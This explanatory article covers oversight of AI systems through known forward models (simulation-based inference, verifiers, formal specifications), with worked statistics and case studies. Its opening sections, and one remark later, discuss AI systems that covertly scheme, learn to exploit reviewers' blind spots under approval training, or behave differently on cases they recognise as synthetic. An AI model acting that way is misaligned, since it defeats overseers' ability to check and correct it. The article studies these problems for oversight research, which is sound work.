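# Overseeing AI through a known forward model when ground truth is out of reach

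## What does it mean to oversee a task through a known forward model?

Forward-model oversight is a way to train or grade an AI system on questions whose right answers nobody can look up. The overseer starts from a *forward model*, which is an account of how hidden facts produce what people can observe, precise enough to generate or score examples. For example, a physicist may have a simulator that computes detector readings from a particle's properties, and a programmer may have a test suite that passes or fails a program. With a simulator, the overseer chooses the answers, simulates the matching observations, trains an AI model on these examples, and then applies it to real cases. Scientists have done this for years and call it *simulation-based inference*. The approach is appealing for AI oversight because it might replace human judgement where that judgement is unreliable.

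### Tasks that people judge badly

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) call a task crisp when experts can verify success and agree on it, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy when the criteria are unclear. Fuzziness alone does little harm. Few people could write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but they can recognise one. Problems arise with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where the criteria are unclear and human judgement is also systematically flawed. One of their examples is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel through. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it.

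Experiments corrected the mistake in physics, but they can't do the same in the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues, which is judging whether the next generation of an AI system is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Researchers can't release the system somewhere it could do serious harm just to see what happens, so they measure stand-ins, such as its behaviour in honesty tests, and then have to judge how well those results indicate whether it is scheming. Random mistakes in human grading tend to average out over many examples, but systematic ones, such as those caused by a shared blind spot, do not. An AI agent trained for human approval will end up making the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

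Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for such work. The first is to train on an easier task, the *training proxy*, and trust the skill to carry over to the *true task*. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. They acknowledge that the proxy is no better than the evaluations behind it, and that nobody can measure how well the skill carries over without some way to grade the true task. The second is *scalable oversight*, which tries to improve the training signal on the true task itself, for instance by splitting it into parts that people can judge or by having two AI systems debate the answer. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing protocols are enough, since some parts will still need difficult judgement and their uncertainties will be correlated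 in ways the protocols cannot handle. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production.

Forward-model oversight falls somewhere between the proxy route and scalable oversight. Like the proxy route, it trains on one set of cases and relies on the result in another. But predicting honesty evaluations only resembles designing a good honesty experiment, whereas synthetic and real cases involve the same task of inferring which hidden value produced an observation. The forward model is an explicit claim that synthetic and real observations arise in the same way, and people can inspect that claim, test parts of it and dispute it. As in scalable oversight, people judge something they are better placed to judge than the answer itself, in this case how an instrument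 behaves, but they do so once, in advance, rather than for every answer. When the forward model is a verifier that scores real answers, the method is even closer to scalable oversight because the signal then comes from the true task.

This approach assumes that someone can judge the forward model better than they can judge the answers. That is often true for a telescope. It is much less clear that anyone could write an adequate forward model for scheming, though the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a way to synthesise training data for a similar purpose. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog about automating alignment research, Anthropic chose to start with failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, and set apart harder problems, such as eliciting information that a model has but does not output.

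### From hidden value to observation and back

Most of the vocabulary comes from statistics. The practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) introduces it with the example of a thrown ball. The angle of the throw is the *latent quantity*, the fact that the overseer wants to know but cannot observe directly. The distance the ball travels is the observation. The forward model is a small simulator that takes an angle, adds a random tailwind and some measurement error, and returns a distance.

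Running the simulator forwards is easy. The overseer wants to go the other way, from a measured distance of 13 metres to the angle behind it, and this reasoning back is *inversion*. It need not have a single answer. A low throw and a high throw can both land at 13 metres, while a throw at an angle in between would go further. The sensible result is therefore a probability distribution over angles. The distribution before anyone measures anything is the *prior*, written p(θ), where θ stands for the latent quantity; in the example it covers plausible angles between 0 and 90 degrees. The distribution after taking the observation x into account is the *posterior*, p(θ|x). Bayes' rule connects them:

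p(θ|x) ∝ p(x|θ) p(θ)

The middle term, the *likelihood*, is the probability that the forward model assigns to the observation x when the latent value is θ. For a thrown ball a statistician could work it out. For a simulator with thousands of random steps this may be impossible, even though anyone with a computer can still run the simulator. Training a model gets around the obstacle in four steps:

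1. Draw a latent value from the prior.
2. Run the forward model on it and record the observation. The value and the observation together make one *synthetic pair*.
3. Repeat this many times (Deistler and colleagues use 1,000 throws) and train a model to recover the latent value from the observation.
4. Give the trained model a real observation and read off its answer. This last step is the *transfer*.

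In step 3 the model outputs a distribution q(θ|x), and training minimises the average of −log q(θ|x) over the synthetic pairs. This penalty is large when the model gives low probability to the value of θ that produced x. With enough pairs and a flexible enough model, the distribution with the lowest average penalty is the posterior. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) notes that with a fixed prior, the problem reduces to supervised learning on simulated pairs.

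Real data enter only at step 4. For example, *Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models* (2026) trained a network on simulated epidemics, then gave it the observed occupancy of intensive-care beds to estimate the epidemic's parameters.

The simulated world starts to differ from the real one at the same step. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) uses separate symbols for what the forward model would produce and for the process that actually produces the data. Its example is a falling feather. In the forward model, a feather dropped from height h lands after √(2h/g) seconds, plus or minus measurement error, where the latent quantity g is the strength of gravity. Delaunoy means this only as a simple example, but it also shows the danger, because the formula leaves out air resistance. A real feather takes much longer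 to land, so a model trained on the formula would infer far too small a value for g, and nothing in its synthetic pairs would reveal the mistake. This kind of difference between the forward model and the real process is a *misspecification*.

### A fault alarm as a worked example

For example, a factory might have machines that sometimes develop an internal fault. Nobody can open a running machine to check, but each one has an alarm. The alarms sound on 90% of faulty machines and 5% of healthy ones, and these two percentages are the entire forward model. The latent quantity is whether a machine has the fault, and the observation is whether its alarm sounds.

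To make synthetic pairs, the designer first picks a prior, say that half of all machines are faulty. A computer then simulates 10,000 machines from that prior and sounds each one's alarm with probability 0.9 or 0.05, depending on whether the machine is faulty. The first row of the table shows the expected counts for this prior, and the second row shows them for a prior in which only one machine in a hundred is faulty.

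| Faulty share in the prior | Faulty, alarm | Faulty, silent | Healthy, alarm | Healthy, silent | Chance of a fault after an alarm | Chance of a fault after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 250 | 4,750 | 94.7% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 9,405 | 15.4% | 0.1% |

A model trained on these pairs only has to learn the probability of a fault after an alarm and the probability of a fault after silence. The average penalty is lowest when each probability equals the share of faulty machines among the matching pairs. With the first prior, 4,500 of the 4,750 alarms come from faulty machines, so the model learns to answer 94.7% after an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the same figure by hand, so this case doesn't need a neural network. A network becomes useful when the observation is something like an hour of vibration recordings.

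In the second row, the alarm works exactly as before, yet the model's answer after an alarm drops from 94.7% to 15.4%, because the trained model has learned the designer's assumption about how common faults are along with the alarm's behaviour. *GenSBI* (2026), on software for simulation-based inference, warns that the network absorbs the training prior in this way, and that changing the prior means training again. Which of the two answers suits a real factory depends on how common faults are there, so matching the assumed rate to the real one is one of several conditions for a sound transfer.

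The 90% and the 5% presumably came from someone taking a batch of machines apart, or putting faults into working ones, and counting alarms. So the method did first need a limited amount of *ground truth*, the correct value of the latent quantity known independently of the forward model. The forward model makes that knowledge usable on machines that nobody will open. To test oversight methods, Bowkis and colleagues suggest other sources of known answers: tasks that experts can grade but non-experts cannot, or research problems that scientists solved after an AI model's training data ended. Both are in limited supply, whereas a forward model can generate as many synthetic pairs as the designer has computing time for.

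### Simulators, verifiers and formal specifications

A simulator generates observations, a verifier scores answers, and a formal specification states what counts as correct. Each can serve as a forward model, though some fit the definition better than others. An overseer also needs the forward model to be trusted and documented, and what that requires differs in each case.

Simulators fit the idea of a known forward model best. As Deistler and colleagues point out, simulation-based inference works even if the simulator is a black box, because training uses only its inputs and outputs. An overseer, however, has to know whether the simulator is right. The standards of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, as summarised by the trade publication Machine Design, separate verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that its predictions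 agree with empirical data. A program for Delaunoy's feather could pass verification and still fail validation because its predictions don't match how real feathers behave.

The strictest standard for the measured numbers inside a simulator comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The JCGM's entry on *metrological traceability* in the field's international vocabulary requires a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations back to a reference, each contributing to the stated uncertainty. For the fault alarm, this would mean a record of which machines people opened, when, how they recognised a fault, and how many they counted. If the 90% comes from nine alarms on ten faulty machines, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

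*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees and grades the world models those guarantees depend on, using a scale from 0 to 5. A simulator that is itself a trained black box gets level 1. Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited get level 3, and models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law get level 4. The low grade for black boxes matters because a learned simulator is often the easiest kind to obtain.

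A verifier takes a proposed answer and accepts or rejects it. In a forward model of a verifier, the answer's actual correctness is the latent quantity and the verdict is the observation. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe verifiers this way in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, with one probability for accepting a wrong answer (a *false acceptance*) and another for rejecting a right one. A verifier that rejects 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones has the same forward model as the fault alarm.

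Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers into programs that compare an answer with a reference, programs that run the answer (as with unit tests for code), and language models acting as judges. All three depend on a trusted answer key or test. Without one, the overseer may only be able to check necessary conditions. For example, a school timetable is wrong if it puts one teacher in two rooms at once, but it may still be bad even if it avoids this. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with such checks, where failing is evidence of an error but passing means only that the check found no error.

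*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) suggests what documentation a verifier would need, using programs that check mathematical answers. Xin applied the synthetic-pair idea to the verifier itself. He took answers known to be right and rewrote them without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop at the end, so every rejection was certain to be an error. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of them. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more, because its tolerance was a fixed fraction of the answer. Xin published a list of the kinds of answer each checker is supposed to handle, counted errors only on those kinds, and recommends that researchers report the exact version and configuration they use. On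 this evidence, an overseer needs error rates for each kind of answer, not just a single overall rate.

Formal specifications fit the definition least well. A specification defines the latent quantity, but it generates no observations and produces no verdict until a checker applies it. In the factory, a specification might define a machine as faulty if it loses more than a certain amount of pressure in an hour. Combined with a reliable checker, a specification can make an almost ideal verifier. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, single out one exceptional case: when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides, the training criterion is the same as the outcome people want. This depends on the theorem being stated precisely. Gupta and Joshi note that the core of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, checks whether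 a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses the problem its author had in mind.

Specifications about the physical world also need a model of the environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that without one, a specification can restrict only what an AI system outputs for a given input, not the consequences of that output. So a specification about harm needs something like a simulator, which must meet all the usual demands on simulators. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, Ammann (2026) expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them as AI systems take over the search for proofs. Trusting a specification then depends on people reading it, testing it on awkward cases and agreeing that it describes what they want, with its assumptions written out where others can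 challenge them.

### Ground truth as something people construct

Someone also has to decide what the latent quantity is. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, argue that this holds for all reference data, including simulated data. In one of their examples, a model trained to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain reached 74% accuracy. When the researchers regrouped the same pixels into five broader classes, a newly trained model reached 92%. The right label set depends on which distinctions people need when choosing a rover's landing site, not on anything about Mars itself.

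Högberg and colleagues also mention synthetic pairs made by inserting artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans. These labels can't be mistaken in the ordinary way, because each nodule is there only because someone put it there. But someone also chose what an artificial nodule looks like, just as someone at the factory decided whether a hairline crack counts as a fault. The paper's title probably claims more than an overseer needs to accept, since a cracked machine is cracked whatever anyone calls it. Still, it is hard to dispute that the answers in a synthetic dataset are correct relative to the definitions and forward model its designer chose.

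Högberg and colleagues want researchers to write such choices down, and to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results. Building several is a lot of work with hand-labelled data, because people have to label everything again. A designer with a simulator can often change the definition of a fault, generate new pairs, retrain, and see within a day how much the answers depended on the definition.

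## When does knowing the forward model justify the transfer?

A model trained on enough synthetic pairs provably approximates the posterior implied by the forward model and the prior. Whether the trained model is right about real cases depends on five conditions: the forward model is correct, the latent quantity is identifiable, the synthetic pairs cover the real cases, the prior suits those cases, and there is enough training. An overseer can examine identifiability and training using the forward model alone. The other three conditions are claims about the real world, so simulation cannot establish them.

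### Why training leads to the posterior

Adding and subtracting log p(θ|x), the log of the true posterior, splits the penalty for each synthetic pair in two:

−log q(θ|x) = −log p(θ|x) + log [p(θ|x) / q(θ|x)]

Averaged over all pairs, the first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the posterior exactly. It depends only on the forward model and the prior, so training can't change it. The average of the second term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far q is from the posterior. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Any reduction in the average penalty therefore brings q closer to the posterior.

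Both *Neural Posterior Estimation for Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Final Outcome Data* (2026) and *AIM* (2026) give this argument. *AIM* also proves that the average divergence shrinks to zero as the number of pairs grows, provided the network can approximate the posterior arbitrarily closely.

In the fault alarm example, exaggerated confidence and excessive caution both increase a model's average penalty. With half the machines faulty, the right answer after an alarm is 94.7%, and a model that gives this answer has an average penalty of 0.206 per alarm. Answering 99% would raise the penalty to 0.252, and answering 80% would raise it to 0.296.

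### How much training is enough

In practice the number of synthetic pairs is finite. Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, using a simulator of microscopic flaws in steel and a true flaw rate they had chosen. With 1,000 observations in each dataset and only 1,000 simulated datasets for training, the trained model's 80% intervals contained the true rate 97% of the time, so they were much too wide. With a million simulated datasets, they contained it 80% of the time, as they should. Each figure comes from 100 repetitions, so it could be off by several points.

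Too little training made this model too cautious, but an overseer can't assume other models will be. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that trained classifiers are often more confident than their accuracy warrants.

The training needed also grows with the size of the problem. For five latent quantities, ten summary numbers and 1,000 observations, Frazier and colleagues calculate that at least 178,000 simulated datasets are needed, whereas a well-known benchmark reported good results with about 10,000. Their calculation assumes a fairly smooth posterior and a network that learns at the best rate theoretically possible, though nobody has proved that the networks in common use reach that rate. Insufficient training is still the easiest of the five problems to deal with, because the designer can hold back some synthetic pairs, check the intervals against the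 known answers, and simulate more data if the intervals fail.

### Getting the forward model right

A forward model is correct when it gives the right probability for each observation given each latent value. It doesn't have to describe everything about the real process. Frazier and colleagues require only a close match on the summaries that the trained model receives. If the factory's model receives only the alarm, it doesn't matter whether the simulator gets the machine's temperature wrong.

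How accurate each number has to be depends on where it enters the calculation. Suppose that 1% of machines are faulty, so a machine that sets off the alarm has a 15% chance of being faulty. If the 90% detection rate came from testing ten faulty machines, the uncertainty about it would only move that chance between 11% and 17%. The 5% false-alarm rate matters far more. If it came from one alarm in tests of twenty healthy machines, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%, which would put the chance of a fault anywhere from about 50% down to 4%. When faults are rare, most alarms come from healthy machines, so an overseer with a limited budget would do better to test more healthy machines than to look for more faulty ones.

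*Identifiability* is the condition that different latent values produce different distributions of observations. Suppose a machine can have either a worn bearing or a leaking seal, and the alarm sounds on 90% of machines with either fault. Nobody can tell the two faults apart from the alarm, however many times it sounds. If the designer's prior made them equally common, the trained model will give them equal probability after every alarm, however long it trains. Those equal probabilities come from the designer's assumption, though a reader could mistake them for a finding.

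The same happens in milder form in partially identified models, where the data narrow down the answer without settling it. *Scale Reliant Inference* (2022) notes that more data eventually stop reducing the uncertainty in these models. An overseer can check for this by changing the prior and retraining. If the answer moves exactly as the prior did, the observations contributed nothing.

### When the prior doesn't fit

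A model trained with faults in half the cases will answer 95% after an alarm even in a factory where 1% of machines are faulty and the right answer is 15%. This error is easy to correct, because Bayes' rule has a simple form when written in odds. For a fault F and an alarm A:

p(F|A) / p(not F|A) = [p(A|F) / p(A|not F)] × [p(F) / p(not F)]

The first bracket is 0.90/0.05, or 18, whatever the prior. Writing the equation once for the old prior and once for the new one, then dividing one by the other, cancels this bracket and leaves:

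new posterior odds = old posterior odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The trained model's answer of 94.7% equals odds of 18 to 1. The prior odds are 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 99 in the factory, so the corrected odds are 18 to 99, a probability of 15.4%. An overseer can apply this correction to the model's output without retraining, although the GenSBI guide recommends retraining for a new prior. If the latent quantity has many possible values, the overseer multiplies each value's posterior by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. *Exploring the BSM parameter space with Neural Network aided Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a paper on theories in particle physics, builds the same ratio into training, so designers can draw simulations from one distribution and still estimate the posterior for another.

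The correction magnifies small errors in confident answers. If a model had learned 99% instead of 94.7%, its training penalty would be only 0.046 higher, but the correction would turn its odds of 99 to 1 into an answer of 50% instead of 15%. The correction also fails if the training prior gave some latent value zero probability, because multiplying zero by any ratio still gives zero.

And someone has to know the new prior. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to estimate it without any ground truth from the new setting. In their example, a clinic trains a pneumonia detector on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease, and then in January the detector reports it in 5% of patients. The true rate may be even higher, since the detector still works from the old, low rate. Their method uses the detector's known error rates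 to work backwards from how often it reports each answer. For the fault alarm, it comes down to one line:

share of faulty machines = (share of alarms − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

If 5.85% of alarms sound, the share of faulty machines is 1%. With 10,000 machines, chance alone would typically put the estimate between 0.5% and 1.5%. The share is identifiable only if the alarm sounds at different rates on faulty and healthy machines, because equal rates would make the formula's denominator zero. More generally, Lipton and colleagues require that the table of how often the detector gives each answer for each true class be invertible.

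A small error in the forward model can cause a large error in the estimate. Suppose the real false-alarm rate is 6%, not 5%, and 1% of machines are faulty. Alarms then sound for 6.84% of machines, and the formula, which still assumes 5%, gives a fault rate of 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. Using that as the prior, the overseer would put the chance of a fault after an alarm at 28%, when it is really 13%.

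### Real cases that the synthetic ones don't cover

*Coverage of the real cases* means that every kind of real observation can also occur among the synthetic ones. Deistler and colleagues describe two ways this can fail in their ball-throwing example. A strong gust might carry the ball further than any simulated throw, because the simulator includes only weak tailwinds. Or someone might throw the ball backwards, which the prior excludes. They warn that in such cases trained networks can behave erratically and give spurious posteriors, rather than a very uncertain answer or the answer for the nearest simulated throw.

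More simulations from the same forward model may not help when the observed data fall far outside the range the model can produce. Frazier and colleagues used a simulator of a fluctuating series whose average variance cannot fall below 1. More training simulations improved the trained model's answers when the observed variance was 0.99, just outside that range, but did not bring them closer to the correct posterior when it was 0.01.

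A correct forward model makes coverage much easier to achieve. If real and synthetic observations arise from latent values in the same way, the two sets can differ only in how common each latent value is. So if the prior makes no latent value more than, say, ten times rarer than it is in reality, no observation will be more than ten times rarer in the synthetic set than in the real one. This is a good reason to choose a broad prior, although Deistler and colleagues point out that a broader prior needs more simulations for the same accuracy.

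In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) first prove a guarantee for yes-or-no classifiers that depends on coverage. If the synthetic data cover the real cases, and no real observation is more than some fixed number of times rarer in the synthetic data than in the real data, the real error approaches the lowest possible error at the same rate as if the training data had been real. The bound on the gap between the two errors is larger when real observations are rarer in the synthetic data. With a network flexible enough to express the right rule, halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples.

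Their second result is that even unlimited synthetic data can't guarantee accuracy on real observations that fall where there are no synthetic data. A flexible enough network can be almost perfect on synthetic data and almost as wrong as possible on those real observations. Synthetic data can't distinguish this network from a good one, because the two differ only on cases that the synthetic data never contain. This is true even if the two kinds of data look very similar. For example, if a simulator produced only readings with an even last digit and the real instrument produced only odd ones, every real reading would have a close synthetic neighbour, yet the two sets would not overlap.

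A partial guarantee still holds if answers can't change too abruptly. Suppose neither the network's log-odds nor the correct log-odds can change by more than 1 for each unit of distance between observations. If both equal 3 at some synthetic observation, neither can change sign within 3 units of it, so the network must also be right about real observations in that neighbourhood. Odunlami and colleagues prove that the extra error on real data is at most the share of real observations outside all such neighbourhoods. The neighbourhoods shrink to nothing near the boundary between the two answers, so the guarantee is weakest for borderline cases. The guarantee also requires a limit on how abruptly the correct answer changes where nobody has examples.

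### The experiment with cats and bears

Odunlami and colleagues tested how much of this matters in practice, using 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and four image generators produced new pictures from the captions. Three generators reproduced the whole set and the fourth made 1,000 pictures, for 32,200 in total. The pictures matched the photographs in content, and many looked photorealistic, but another network could distinguish them from the photographs almost perfectly. The two sets therefore seem to overlap very little, and the impossibility result applies when that is so.

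The researchers then deliberately trained a bad classifier on generated pictures with the right labels and real photographs with the wrong ones. In the most extreme case, its error rate was 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on real photographs, so a test on generated pictures alone would have made it look excellent.

Ordinary training did not produce this result. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks from 14 families on generated pictures alone. Those with lower error on generated pictures also tended to have lower error on photographs. For the best generator, error on generated pictures accounted for 92% of the variation in error on photographs. The researchers write that a network like the bad one would almost certainly never arise in a normal training run. They attribute this to how neural networks tend to generalise, but leave open why ordinary cases turn out so much better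 than the worst case.

A strong correlation helps an overseer choose the better of two models, but it doesn't show how often the better one is wrong on real cases. Measuring that requires real cases with known answers. Odunlami and colleagues recommend careful validation on real data for this reason, but an overseer without ground truth can't do it. Ordinary training also doesn't encourage a network to treat real cases differently from synthetic ones, but this might not hold if the system being overseen could recognise synthetic cases.

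In a smaller test, the researchers gradually moved the synthetic data away from the real data in two dimensions. At one distance, the best training runs still reached the lowest possible error on real data, while the worst did no better than guessing.

### Which rule stays the same

These theorems assume that synthetic and real data share the rule from observation to label. The same picture must have the same chance of showing a bear whether it comes from a generator or a camera. A forward model fixes the rule in the other direction, from latent value to observation. Lipton and colleagues call a change in the data *covariate shift* if the first rule stays fixed and *label shift* if the second does. Label shift suits cases where the hidden fact causes the observation, as a disease causes symptoms or a fault sets off an alarm.

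In the fault alarm example, the synthetic data covers the factory's observations, but the rule from observation to label changes. Alarms and silence are both common in the synthetic data, where half the machines are faulty. In a factory with 1% faulty machines, silence is only 1.8 times as common as it was in training, and alarms are rarer. But an alarm meant a fault 95% of the time in training, and in the factory it means one 15% of the time. The guarantee that Odunlami and colleagues prove therefore doesn't apply, and an overseer who checked only coverage would miss the problem.

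The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that both rules can hold at once if the observation settles the answer completely. A clear photograph of a bear shows a bear however rare bears are, so changing the proportion of bears doesn't change how to read it. Evidence about an AI system's honesty is unlikely to be that decisive, so a model that assesses it will need a suitable prior as well as good coverage. The impossibility result also applies to forward models, because training does not constrain a flexible network's answers to observations that never occur in its training data, whichever rule is fixed.

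### Small errors accumulate

A forward model can be wrong even when it meets every other condition and nothing looks unusual. Suppose a factory gauge measures a machine's pressure loss with random noise, and the simulator describes the noise perfectly but omits a constant bias equal to a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The real readings look just like simulated ones. The trained model averages the readings and reports a 95% interval around the average. The table shows how often this interval contains the true value.

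| Number of readings | Half-width of the interval, in units of the noise | Bias, in standard errors | How often the interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.196 | 1.0 | 83% |
| 384 | 0.100 | 1.96 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 3.2 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 10 | almost never |

The bias is only a tenth of the noise in every row, but the interval narrows in proportion to the square root of the number of readings. At 384 readings, the bias equals half the interval's width, so the interval contains the true value half the time. At 10,000 readings, the chance that it does is less than one in a thousand trillion. Whether an error of this size matters depends on the decision, but the reported uncertainty is wrong either way.

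More training can't fix this, because the model already gives the right posterior for the wrong forward model, and more data make the problem worse. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020), on models of the electrical activity of cells, explains that a posterior under an incorrect model usually still concentrates with more data, but around the value that makes that model fit best. The posterior's uncertainty describes that value, not the physical quantity people want to know.

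Surveys are a real example, since treating respondents as a random sample amounts to a forward model of how answers arise. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared three American surveys with official vaccination figures. The smallest, by Axios and Ipsos, had wide 95% intervals that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 cases. A far larger survey, by Delphi and Facebook, had intervals so narrow that they had essentially no chance of containing it. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same square-root growth for election polls when the link between people's votes and their willingness to respond is fixed. In its data on the 2024 US presidential election, the states with bigger samples had bigger errors in Donald Trump's predicted vote share.

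Wrong assumptions about independence accumulate in a similar way. Suppose each machine has two alarms, and the simulator treats them as independent. When both sound, the odds of a fault go up by a factor of 18 twice, so with 1% of machines faulty, the model gives a 77% probability of a fault. If the second alarm shares the first one's circuit and always repeats it, it adds no information, and the correct probability is still 15%. Checking the alarms one at a time would not reveal the mistake, because each alarm's error rates are exactly as documented. An overseer would make the same mistake by combining several AI judges with a shared blind spot as if their errors were independent.

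### A limit on how much error the transfer can add

A simple bound covers all these failures at once. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. A model's being wrong is itself an event, defined by the latent value and the observation together, so its probability can't differ between synthetic and real cases by more than this distance:

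real error ≤ synthetic error + total variation distance

*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) gives the bound in this form. *Multi-source Domain Adaptation via Weighted Joint Distributions Optimal Transport* (2020) extends it to any penalty with a fixed maximum by multiplying the distance by that maximum. The bound doesn't apply to the log penalty used in training, which has no maximum.

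For the biased gauge, the distance is 4% for a single reading, so the bias can add at most four percentage points to any error rate. The distance rises to 67% for 384 readings together and to nearly 100% for 10,000, where the bound is no longer useful. An overseer therefore has to calculate the distance for all the evidence the model combines, rather than for each reading separately.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives two reasons why such bounds are hard to use. No one can accurately estimate the distance between arbitrary distributions from a finite sample, and the distance is often too strict because it counts differences that would not affect any model of the relevant kind. The paper proposes a weaker distance, which researchers can estimate by training a classifier to tell unlabelled synthetic and real observations apart. But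 the resulting bound also includes the combined error, on both kinds of data, of the best single classifier, and estimating that error requires real labels.

With a documented forward model, the overseer can partly avoid the first problem by using the instrument's tolerances to calculate the distance instead of estimating it from samples. If the prior is right, the distance is the gap between the assumed and real distributions of observations, averaged over latent values. For example, if the calibration record shows that the false-alarm rate is within one percentage point of 5%, and everything else is exact, the transfer adds at most about one percentage point of error.

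An average can hide a failure on rare cases, though. Suppose that 1% of machines are faulty and the alarm detects none of them instead of the expected 90%. The total variation distance is only 0.9%, and the overall error rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points. To guard against this, the overseer should apply the bound to faulty and healthy machines separately. Among the faulty machines, the distance is 90%. Adding the 10% of faults that the alarm was already expected to miss, the bound on the error rate is 100%.

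## How have models trained on simulations done when the truth could be checked?

Models trained on simulations have given useful answers about real cases when the simulator described well-understood physics and someone had measured how the instrument behaved. They have done worse when experts disagreed about what the simulator should contain. Cosmologists can test this by training a network on one simulator's output and applying it to another's. In those tests, the networks' stated uncertainties have often been too small, even when their answers were fairly accurate.

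### A drone's orientation from synthetic silhouettes

Srinivas, Acharla and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic-to-Real ViT-Based Pose Estimation of a Noncooperative UAV*, trained a network to estimate a drone's orientation, the latent quantity, from one infrared image. The forward model is a 3D computer model of the aircraft, plus a description of how the camera blurs and shades its outline. They generated 100,000 synthetic images and trained on 80% of them, using no real images. To get ground truth, they put a 3D-printed copy of the drone on a motorised mount, took 77,077 infrared pictures, and used the motor positions as the correct answers.

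The average error on the real pictures was 19.2 degrees and the median was 10.6 degrees. Much of that accuracy came from simulating the camera's effects accurately. When the training images were plain white silhouettes, the average error was 34.3 degrees. Adding generic blur and noise reduced it to 28.4 degrees. The researchers then measured the brightness, unevenness and soft edges of the drone in a single real image, without using its orientation, and applied those measurements to the synthetic images. This reduced the error by a further 9.3 degrees. The images with generic blur and noise showed the drone's interior as far too bright, at 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a real average of 0.54.

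Each image also fit four possible orientations, because a fixed-wing drone has nearly the same silhouette if its nose and tail, or its top and bottom, swap places. The researchers trained the network to give any of the four, then used two extra bits of information to choose between them. In the field, a radar would supply these bits, but the laboratory had no radar, so the researchers computed them from the true orientation. Without them, the average error was 130.5 degrees, no better than the 126.5 degrees expected from random guessing. With them, 4.1% of the answers were still more than 90 degrees off. A filter that combined successive images removed those large errors and reduced the average error to 8.7 degrees, helped by the mount moving only 3 degrees at a time.

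This is a real success for synthetic training, but on one aircraft shape and one camera, with a perfect radar.

### Gravitational waves and the slow way of getting the same answer

Two merging black holes send out ripples in space that detectors on Earth can pick up. Physicists want to infer the black holes' masses, spins and distance from the signal. They have a good forward model, which combines a waveform calculated from general relativity with a description of each detector's noise. But nobody can measure the black holes any other way, so real events have no ground truth. Physicists can still check how well a network trained on simulations inverts the forward model, by comparing its posterior with one that conventional software computes slowly from the same model.

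Su, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*, tested a neural network on two real gravitational-wave events. The network estimates the usual properties of the black holes along with six possible departures from general relativity. Its results agreed with those of independent conventional analyses. It took 38 minutes for GW150914 and 4.4 hours for GW250114, while the conventional method took 177 and 238 hours.

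The extra speed also made a new kind of check practical. The result for GW150914 differed slightly from what general relativity predicts, so Su and colleagues simulated 1,000 similar signals that followed the theory exactly. About 11.5% of them gave a difference at least as large, so the difference for GW150914 is weak evidence against the theory. Conventional analyses take 177 hours each, so running 1,000 of them one after another would take about 20 years.

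Part of the agreement comes from a correction called *importance sampling*. The network proposes many possible values, and each value θ gets a weight:

weight = p(x|θ) p(θ) / q(θ|x)

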